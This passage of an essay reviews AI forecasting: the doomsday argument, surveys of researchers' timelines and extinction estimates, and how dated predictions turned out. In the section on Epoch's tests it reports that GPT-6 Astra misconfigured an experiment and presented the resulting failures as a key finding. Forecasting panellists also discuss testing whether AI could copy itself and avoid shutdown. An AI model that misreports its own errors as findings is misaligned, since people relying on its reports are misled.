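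Unlike the contestant, however, we have always known roughly when we live. The philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks (2007), in *Reasoning about the future*, argues that our ordinary estimates of risk already take our place in history into account. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within 770 years at 5 per cent has based that figure on present weapons and institutions. In the urn example, the even odds come from before the draw. The doomsday argument needs a similar estimate from someone who knows about all these dangers but not their own birth rank, and Bostrom admits it is unclear whether we can even conceive of such a state. This is a serious gap, because the thousandfold shift applies only to odds that leave out birth rank.

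### Which minds count

The argument's result also depends on the choice of reference class, the set of observers from which we treat ourselves as drawn. Suppose that 200 billion humans will live in any case, and that 200 trillion machine minds may or may not follow them. Our birth rank has no bearing on whether the machine minds will exist if the reference class includes only humans, but it shifts the odds a thousandfold against them if the class includes machine minds too.

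Leslie thought we could choose the class to suit the question. We could count descendants with three arms or "godlike intelligence" as human, or leave them out if we cared only about people like ourselves. He also thought the choice made little difference for the next few centuries, because machines that people would call human were unlikely to appear in that time. Bostrom points out that many researchers expected human-level machines much sooner. He also objects that one person cannot give the same event two different odds. Some classes also give absurd results. If you count only people born on or after the day you were born, you should expect the world to end very soon.

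Olum uses a thought experiment to show how odd it is for the odds to depend on who counts as an observer. God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten humans in numbered rooms. If it lands tails, he creates the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees in further rooms. If chimpanzees count as observers, a human in one of the first ten rooms should be almost certain that the coin landed heads. If they don't, the odds stay even. The human would therefore have to study chimpanzees' minds to work out the odds.

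Brewer and colleagues argue that the problem mostly disappears if the class is at least as large as the question requires. Someone asking about all minds must count all minds, and can ask separately what fraction of them are human. So a forecast about machine successors has to include them in the class. They add that the class need not depend on consciousness, so we can reason about life in the universe without knowing whether language models are conscious. But nobody has a rule for whether a program that can run as a million copies, pause and restart counts as one observer or a million.

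*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that if machine intelligences commonly outlast their makers, a randomly chosen observer might be more likely to be artificial than biological. Our being biological would then be some evidence that such machines are rare. But our being biological would be equally unsurprising if machines were common and did not count as observers, or if we were not random observers.

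### Whether existing favours a longer future

Dieks proposed in 1992 that our existence is evidence for a larger total number of people, because a longer history gives each of us more chances to be born. A history with 200 trillion people offers a thousand times as many chances as one with 200 billion, so our existence raises its relative odds a thousandfold. *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, by Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), showed that taking our birth rank into account lowers those odds by exactly the same factor, which restores the prior odds.

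Olum defends this reply with another coin toss, in which heads creates ten people and tails creates a thousand. He thinks that each person, before seeing a room number, should be 99 per cent confident of tails, because a hundred times as many possible people would be right to believe tails as would be right to believe heads. Anyone who then learns they are in one of the first ten rooms should return to even odds. Leslie and Bostrom would start with even odds and, after seeing such a room number, be 99 per cent confident of heads.

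Olum also argues that the doomsday reasoning would give people magical powers. Suppose a nearby star has a 90 per cent chance of exploding, which would damage the Earth but not kill everyone. People firmly resolve to settle space, and so multiply their eventual numbers a thousandfold, only if the star explodes. By the doomsday reasoning, this resolution lowers the chance of an explosion to below 1 per cent, even if the star's fate was settled long ago.

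Dieks's reply creates a bias towards universes with many observers. In Bostrom's example, physicists have two equally plausible theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them that they don't need an experiment, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. The same reasoning would make an infinite universe certain without any observation. *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* calls the assumption behind the reply ad hoc for reasons of this kind. Olum is willing to side with the philosopher, but suggests that we might also give theories a lower prior in proportion to the size of the universe they propose. He would have to limit that penalty to theories of the universe, because applying it to human history would bring back the doomsday shift.

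Radford Neal tried to avoid the dispute in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He asks only how likely it is that someone with exactly your memories exists. Person number 100 billion exists in both histories and is equally likely to have your memories in either, so the odds don't change. Brewer and colleagues object that this method also favours crowded universes. In one of their examples, a person who knows only that she exists becomes 99.9 per cent sure that life begins on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

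Their own method keeps the doomsday shift but avoids that conclusion. They call the shift modest and say that strong prior evidence can easily outweigh it. However, few people have evidence about the next thousand years strong enough to outweigh a factor of 1,000.

Knowing about other civilisations could also remove the shift. Bostrom imagines a million civilisations that end after 200 billion people and a million that reach 200 trillion. Most people live in the large ones, so belonging to a civilisation suggests that it is large, which exactly offsets the evidence from being early in it that it is small. Since we know of no others, we can't make that correction. If we only suspect that they exist, the argument becomes evidence that short-lived civilisations are common, which would put the Great Filter ahead of us.

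### A shift without a date or a cause

Even if every assumption holds, the argument only adjusts prior odds of extinction that must be estimated separately. It adjusts them by the same factor whether the danger is a virus, a war or a machine, so it doesn't show which one to prevent. Leslie raised his own estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries from about 5 to 40 per cent. He took the argument as a reason for greater caution rather than despair, since people can still improve the prior odds by reducing the dangers.

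Humanity could also last a long time even if the total number of humans is small. If the population fell to 100 million and people lived for a century, there would be about a million births a year, and the next 100 billion births would take 100,000 years. People might also turn into beings outside the reference class. The argument would then show only that this change is likely to come before vastly more humans have lived.

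## What surveys of experts and forecasting panels say

The doomsday argument requires prior odds, which could come from people who build AI or have a record of accurate forecasting. Researchers have asked both groups when machines will match people and how likely a catastrophe is. But they have defined "matching people" in so many ways that we can't treat the median forecasts as a single series.

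### The early polls

In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists on how long it would take to build a computer with adult human-level intelligence. Nobody chose five years, one person chose 10 years, 17 chose 20 years, 19 chose 50 years and 25 chose more than 50 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people.

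The median answer was therefore 50 years, or 2022. In *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015), Katja Grace notes that this was longer than people estimated in almost all later surveys, although early AI researchers have a reputation for absurd optimism. She adds that the survey had so few options that someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up. When Michie asked about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

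Later polls show how much forecasts depend on who is asked. At a conference in 2006 for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth project, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one per cent said never, and another 41 per cent said more than 50 years. Three years later, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) attracted people who were already trying to build machines with broad human abilities. Twenty-one of those attending gave a median estimate of 2045 for when machines would do Nobel-level research.

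Müller and Bostrom tried to reach a wider range of people in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that science continued without major disruption. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 answered. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075.

The 2040 figure depends heavily on the 72 respondents from AGI conferences, whose median was 2040. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh complained that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts. Walsh asked authors from mainstream AI and robotics conferences about the same milestone, and their medians fell in the 2060s. He also asked online readers of an article about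 a poker program, who expected it before 2040.

Müller and Bostrom worried that sceptics had stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, had refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three then responded. Their answers did not suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, but three people are too few to show much. The published medians also leave out anyone who answered "never". For the 90 per cent date, 28 people gave that answer, so the median of 2075 is earlier than it would be if they were included.

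### The large surveys of AI authors

Grace and her colleagues have since surveyed everyone who published at leading AI conferences, which leaves less room for choosing a sympathetic audience. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they contacted 1,634 researchers in 2016 and received 352 responses. Their milestone was much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone chose to use them. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061.

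That date barely changed for several years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a separate survey from 2019, which gave 2060 for machines that could do every or almost every human task. A few people from the 2016 survey answered again, and their combined date went from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. In 2022 Grace's team repeated its own survey and got 2060.

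*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 2,778 authors surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous round. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two rounds. Grace's team had also widened the survey from two conferences to six publication venues, but authors from the original two gave answers similar to the others', so the wider sample does not explain the earlier date.

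Some respondents to the same survey forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. Their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. Yet occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. People who think about occupations may picture particular jobs and the obstacles to automating them, even when the question is only about what is feasible. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the experts' date for human-level AI is choosing one of two answers to nearly the same question.

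In a smaller change of wording, Grace's team gave some people a probability and asked for the year, and gave others a year and asked for the probability. The second format tends to produce later dates, so the team combined answers from both.

The 2023 round is still the usual source for researchers' forecast dates, although it predates most of the progress described earlier. Grace wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon", in reply to a forum post by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* More recent polling has also covered policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

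### The panel and the staff poll of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines a superforecaster as someone who ranked in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament, or who did very well on a public forecasting site. The tournament's questions were about geopolitics and resolved quickly enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes.

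In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about an AI system that could outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks. The system had to be on commercial sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

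The median of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees this century, a condition the institute's heading for this result omits. If there is an 80 per cent chance of agreement this century, and an even chance that any such agreement comes by 2050, the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is 40 per cent. It would not reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, because the two medians may come from different people.

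The panellists were also predicting how their colleagues would vote on whether AI had reached the milestone, and they might expect those colleagues to recognise it late. In a similar question in 2025, the institute had asked which of three scenarios panellists would say was closest to reality in 2030, but reported the answers as the chances of the scenarios themselves. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised the question, and the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23 per cent of panellists to choose rapid progress.

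In Anthropic's poll, staff expected much faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with only 5 per cent of US workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults, polled in August. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve.

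| Poll | Number of answers | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 62 | Intelligence at adult human level | 2022 (median of single estimates) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | The same | 2060 |
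| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | Not given here | Panel agrees that AI beats most professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | Not given here | The same | 2047, if this century |

Anthropic's staff may be better informed than others. They can see models before release, and 59 per cent of them said AI cut the time for a well-suited task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 per cent of US adults who use AI at work. But they also have a financial interest in the company's success, and people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take a job there. The poll can't separate the effects of better information, self-interest and self-selection.

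AI company employees sometimes warn of risks despite their self-interest. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They warned of a real risk that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control AI. Because signing was voluntary, the number of signatories does not show what most of their colleagues think. People who work on existential risk also expect human-level AI early. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leading figures in that field, the median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033.

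### Asking about extinction

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to divide 100 per cent among five possible outcomes of human-level AI. On average, respondents gave 18 per cent to an "existential catastrophe", but the AGI group gave 24 per cent and the most-cited authors 8 per cent. In the 2023 survey, the median author gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something similar. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the figure by noting that the survey worded the question in four ways, one of which produced a median of 10 per cent and the others 5 per cent.

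These wordings all asked for a percentage, however, and the answer format may affect people's answers more than the description of the disaster does. In a study published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5 per cent, or 1 in 20. Others were asked to complete the phrase "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some rare events, and their median was about 1 in 15 million. Most people have little practice with very small probabilities, and they may write 5 per cent when they only mean that something is unlikely.

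Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat, and reports critics' objection that such scenarios distract from present harms. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) says that only 3 per cent of researchers mentioned extinction when a University College London survey let them name their own concerns. This is consistent with the 5 per cent median, because someone can think extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still name misinformation first.

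### Why experts and superforecasters did not converge

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to see whether discussion would bring experts and superforecasters closer together. The 169 participants made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and could revise their answers. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups on whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent.

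One reason is that superforecasters tend to start with how often something has happened before, and humans have never gone extinct. Many of the experts thought a machine more capable than people had no useful precedent, so they gave more weight to arguments about how it might behave. Neither group could show that its starting point was right. The organisers could not reward accuracy about 2100, so for long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

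The experts were also not a random sample of AI researchers. Many had chosen to study existential risk, presumably because it already worried them. Superforecasters could therefore attribute the experts' concern to selection, while the experts could answer that the superforecasters knew too little about AI.

The institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group. It chose 22 superforecasters and experts, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to find out what drove their disagreement (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent.

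Participants looked for a question whose answer would bring their views closer by 2030. The best they found was whether independent evaluators would discover that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups. Their views on the next thousand years were much closer, and both groups saw a substantial chance that AI would cause some kind of disaster in that time. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become that dangerous and how well society would adapt in the meantime.

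### Survey dates that have already passed

Michie's median date of 2022 passed without a machine of adult human intelligence, so at least 37 of the 62 answers were too early. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave only a 10 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2022, and Grace's 2016 respondents gave about a 10 per cent chance by 2025. The absence of such machines by those dates is weak evidence of how accurate either group was, because nine out of ten events given a 10 per cent chance should fail to happen.

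Asked about particular tasks, they expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could do so in 2022. They expected AI to produce and prove theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals by about 2060, but it was already settling famous open problems in 2026. Respondents at the 2009 AGI conference expected AI to pass a Turing test by 2040, and language models have already fooled human judges. Later respondents therefore often underestimated machines, whereas Michie's had overestimated them.

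Superforecasters did worse than experts on some of these near-term questions. Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted how well AI would score by June 2025 on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent to the results that occurred, compared with 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent for superforecasters. This suggests that skill at forecasting elections and wars does not transfer fully to AI, but it does not show that the experts are right about extinction, since AI can improve quickly without killing everyone.

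The 2026 panel soon ran into the same problem. Its members predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, up from a previous best of an hour and a half.

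Results like these can correct a forecast for next year, but they don't settle one for 2050. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as people who expected them later. Long-range dates also move back and forth with recent news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that most revisions by the forecasters it tracked made the date earlier in 2023 and 2024, and later in 2025. Every tracked forecaster who revised a date between January and April 2026 made it earlier.

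## How the dated forecasts turned out, and why they erred

The most famous forecasts of machine intelligence came from individuals, not polls, and many of their deadlines have passed. We can score a forecast only if we know what its author said would happen and by when, and some famous ones leave one of these unclear. In the table, "missed" means the deadline passed without the event, even if it happened later. "Too vague" means fair-minded people could score the forecast either way.

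| Forecaster and year | What was to happen | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A machine fools an average questioner 30% of the time | About 2000 | Missed; met by 2025 at the latest |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Missed by 30 years |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer finds and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed by decades; now met |
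| Simon, 1957 | Machines handle every kind of problem that people do | "A visible future" | Too vague |
| Simon, 1960 (reprinted 1965) | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 (or 1985) | Missed; still not met |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may" surpass us in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" | Too vague; had not happened when he died in 2016 |
| Good, 1962 | Self-improving machines transform science | 1978 | Missed |
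| McCarthy, 1963 | A fully intelligent machine | 1973 | Missed, though it was a goal and we know of it second-hand |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of AI is "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | Missed if a generation is 30 years; otherwise too vague |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |
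| Moravec, 1978 | Machines match people, given an effort like the Apollo programme | 1988 | Untested, because nobody made the effort |
| Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million supercomputer matches the brain's computing | 2010 | Met, by his measure of the brain |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap hardware matches the brain's computing | 2020s | Met, by his measure of the brain |
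| Moravec, 1988 to 2008 | Machines match people | 2038 to 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing | 2023 | Missed by a factor of more than 300 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A machine passes a demanding Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

No forecast of general human or superhuman intelligence has yet come true by its deadline. The two clear successes are Moravec's forecasts about hardware, which he could work out from a trend in prices. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion, from their case studies, that forecasts based on an explicit model do better than those based on judgement alone.

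### Turing's thirty per cent

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ bits of memory would do well in his test. He expected that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling it from a person after five minutes.

No program managed this in open conversation by 2000. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges at an event in London, but it posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and odd answers. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published a more careful trial in 2025, in which participants spent five minutes talking to a person and a program at the same time. When the program was the language model GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular sort of character, participants judged it to be the human 73 per cent of the time.

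The same trial suggests that Turing's threshold was low. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns what people type back into questions, passed for human 23 per cent of the time. Turing also greatly underestimated how much memory a machine would need. Llama 3.1, another model that beat his threshold, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6 × 10¹² bits, thousands of times what he expected.

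In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, Turing said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance in his test with no questions barred. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is for a test closer to this one than to Turing's five-minute test. He has a public bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece, and the machine has to fool at least two of the judges. If Kurzweil wins, Turing's forecast for the stricter test will have been at least 23 years too pessimistic, although his forecast for the five-minute test was too optimistic.

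### What machines could do by the end of 2026

People now disagree about whether human-level machines already exist. The best evidence that they do comes from mathematics. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) described AI as superhuman at solving open problems. Of the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The most solved in any earlier year was four.

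OpenAI published results on 372 open problems on a single day in October. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63 per cent of these were full solutions and another 27 per cent solved special cases. The results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven. No human mathematician could do that across so many fields, although the model failed on most of the problems.

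Tests of ordinary work give different results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that employees of the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

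Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the standard for employees. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. A high benchmark score is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model does a job. Models are getting closer to the employee standard, however. Epoch had already removed one charting task from its test because a model could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

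AI agents have more room to improve at freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test that gave agents real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decided whether a paying client would accept the work. The best agent produced acceptable work on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent when the test began.

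Good's forecasts depend on whether machines can design better machines. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a trial in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published. The agents hadn't seen the human method, and their best attempt achieved only 15 per cent of its improvement. This was a single comparison, but it suggests that machines that help researchers a great deal may still be poor at doing a whole research project alone.

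Whether all this amounts to human-level intelligence depends on the definition. Latent Space reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived. The business professor Ethan Mollick was a little more cautious about Fable 5.2, calling it "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A "jagged" model is far better at some tasks than at others that people find no harder.

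Machines still fall short of Simon's standard of doing any work that a person can do, and of Good's ultraintelligent machine. Minsky's 1967 forecast is harder to judge. He wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and a reader in 2026 might well agree. If so, he was right about what would happen but expected it about thirty years too early.

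### How common the early optimism was

People often cite the overly optimistic forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s as a reason to distrust forecasts today. Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at the Open Philanthropy Project, checked the original sources to find out how common that optimism was. He concluded that it peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers have exaggerated some of it.

Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be technically capable of "any work that a man can do," and they weren't. Muehlhauser dates this forecast, one of the most quoted, to 1960, though many writers give 1965, the year Simon reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level intelligence in mind, because the same passage predicted that people would keep an economic advantage in face-to-face services and in work that required flexibility in rough surroundings, such as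 driving earth-moving equipment. But this context softens only the economic forecast, since Simon still expected machines to be technically capable of all this work.

The most extreme forecast of the period appeared in 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky may never have said it. He denied the quotation and wrote a long rebuttal, and the article contained plenty of errors. It called Turing "Ronald", for example, and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months without guidance, when it could barely get along a straight corridor. There is better evidence for McCarthy's ten-year goal, but it comes only from Moravec, who described the goal 25 years later.

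Other researchers of the time were more careful. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that people and computers might work as partners for 15 years before machines could do much thinking alone, but that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". In Michie's 1972 poll, most respondents chose 50 years or longer. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that AI would take between five and 500 years and would need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

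The second boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One worked out which parts customers' computer orders needed and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Few experts of that period talked about human-level machines, so AI researchers have not always promised them within twenty years.

Some of the founders were confident because they believed that playing great chess relied on the same principles as all other intelligent behaviour, so a program that mastered chess would have captured the essence of thought. Many also expected to find out how people think within years. Both beliefs were reasonable guesses before anyone had tested them, but the forecast dates depended heavily on such theories of the mind.

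These forecasts are also a biased sample, because people remember the boldest ones. They are good evidence that brilliant founders can be badly overconfident, but weaker evidence of what the average researcher believed.

### Experts, amateurs and lifetimes

Armstrong and Sotala tried to avoid this bias in 2012 by analysing 95 dated forecasts together. They found that experts' dates looked no different from amateurs', but the amateurs may have repeated what experts told them. The forecasts were also far from independent, and agreement among friends who discuss a question adds little evidence. About 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in a collection that Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

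More than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Good's forecasts fit this pattern, with guesses of 20 years in 1959 and 16 in 1962, and a central estimate of 24 years in 1970. Bostrom later suggested that two decades is convenient because it is near enough to attract attention, far enough away for a few unforeseen breakthroughs to happen, and often about as long as the forecaster has left to work.

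The computer scientist Pattie Maes had noticed that colleagues who hoped to escape death by moving their minds into computers tended to expect the technology towards the end of their own lives. The writer Kevin Kelly named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala also checked the forecasts for this pattern by comparing their dates with the forecasters' life expectancies, and did not find it.

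A date within the forecaster's lifetime is not suspicious in itself, because a forty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years will usually expect to see it, whether or not she wants to. The comparison with life expectancy is a better test, since wishful thinking should produce a cluster of dates just before the forecasters' likely deaths. The absence of such a cluster does not rule out wishful thinking in individual cases. Kurzweil, who has long hoped to live until the singularity, will be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for it.

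The later case studies show that it is hard to tell in advance which forecasters to trust. By the usual standards, the organisers of the Dartmouth project should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, who had never built an AI program. In the 1960s Dreyfus argued that early programs did well only on tidy problems, and that ordinary human skill does not consist of following explicit rules. Armstrong and colleagues judge his work very prescient and think it could have improved AI research if he had been less hostile to the researchers. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time, but can't be sure. Dreyfus's best arguments were against programs built from hand-written rules, however, so they apply less to today's models, which learn from examples.

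### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil has made enough short-range predictions for people to calculate a success rate. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his books and judged 86 per cent of them entirely or essentially correct.

Armstrong gave volunteers Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and they marked each as true, false or something in between. In fewer than half of their verdicts, they judged a prediction true or mostly true. Among the predictions, Kurzweil correctly expected short-range wireless links to start replacing cables, but wrongly expected people to create most text by dictating it to a computer. Armstrong and colleagues still thought his record surprisingly good, because detailed predictions ten years ahead usually fail. But they called his self-assessment very inaccurate and said this cast some doubt on his later predictions.

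Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and the volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false. Kurzweil did much worse predicting twenty years ahead than ten, which is a modest reason for caution about his forecast for 2045. It is only modest because most of these predictions were about consumer technology and everyday life, and a forecaster could get those wrong and still be right about machine intelligence.

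The difference between his marks and the volunteers' also shows how much a score depends on the person giving it. Forecasters often predict that something will be "common" or "routine", and a generous marker can give credit if only a few people do it. Forecasters who mark their own work have the opportunity and a reason to be generous.

### Wrong dates, wrong order, wrong kind

Errors of date are the easiest to recognise, but they do not necessarily mean that a forecaster misunderstood what was coming. Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Turing allowed fifty years for machines to pass his test, which took them at most seventy-five. Respondents to recent surveys often erred in the other direction, expecting machines to take longer than they did.

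Forecasters have often been wrong about the order in which machines would acquire skills. Good wrote in 1962 that the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine as capable as a human baby would cost many times more, but that one as capable as a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby. In his 1999 book *Robot*, Moravec expected robots with roughly the abilities of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. Both men assumed that machines would master movement and perception before they could do science.

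Instead, language models were writing essays and programs while robots still struggled with housework. The models learned language from huge amounts of text, mostly without the experience of moving around that a lizard or a baby has. Moravec's error is odd because he had pointed out in 1988 that it is easier to make computers reason like adults than to make them perceive and move like one-year-olds. He seems to have expected the difficulty of perception and movement to delay intelligent machines until robots had overcome it.

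Even within mathematics, AI systems gained skills in an unusual order. djbinder recalls that a few years ago people were mocking language models for failing to multiply numbers reliably, something calculators had done for decades. Leech and colleagues note that in 2021 AI systems still struggled with simple primary-school word problems. Anyone who expected the models to learn mathematics in the order a child does would have thought research mathematics was much further off than it was.

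Simon's forecast was at least a generation early, but he was more accurate about the order in which machines would take over work. He expected people to keep their greatest advantage in physical work in rough surroundings, face-to-face services and some problem-solving without set procedures. Epoch's results partly support him, since Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. His description of how people and machines would divide work was more useful than those in many later forecasts.

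An error of kind is more serious, because the forecast event may never happen in the expected form. Most of these forecasters imagined a single moment when a machine would reach human level in general. If machines become superhuman at mathematics while they are still careless research assistants, there may be no such moment, and two people judging the same machine could date the arrival of human-level intelligence decades apart. Kurzweil's and Vinge's remaining deadlines could pass with supporters announcing success and critics pointing to whatever machines still do badly.

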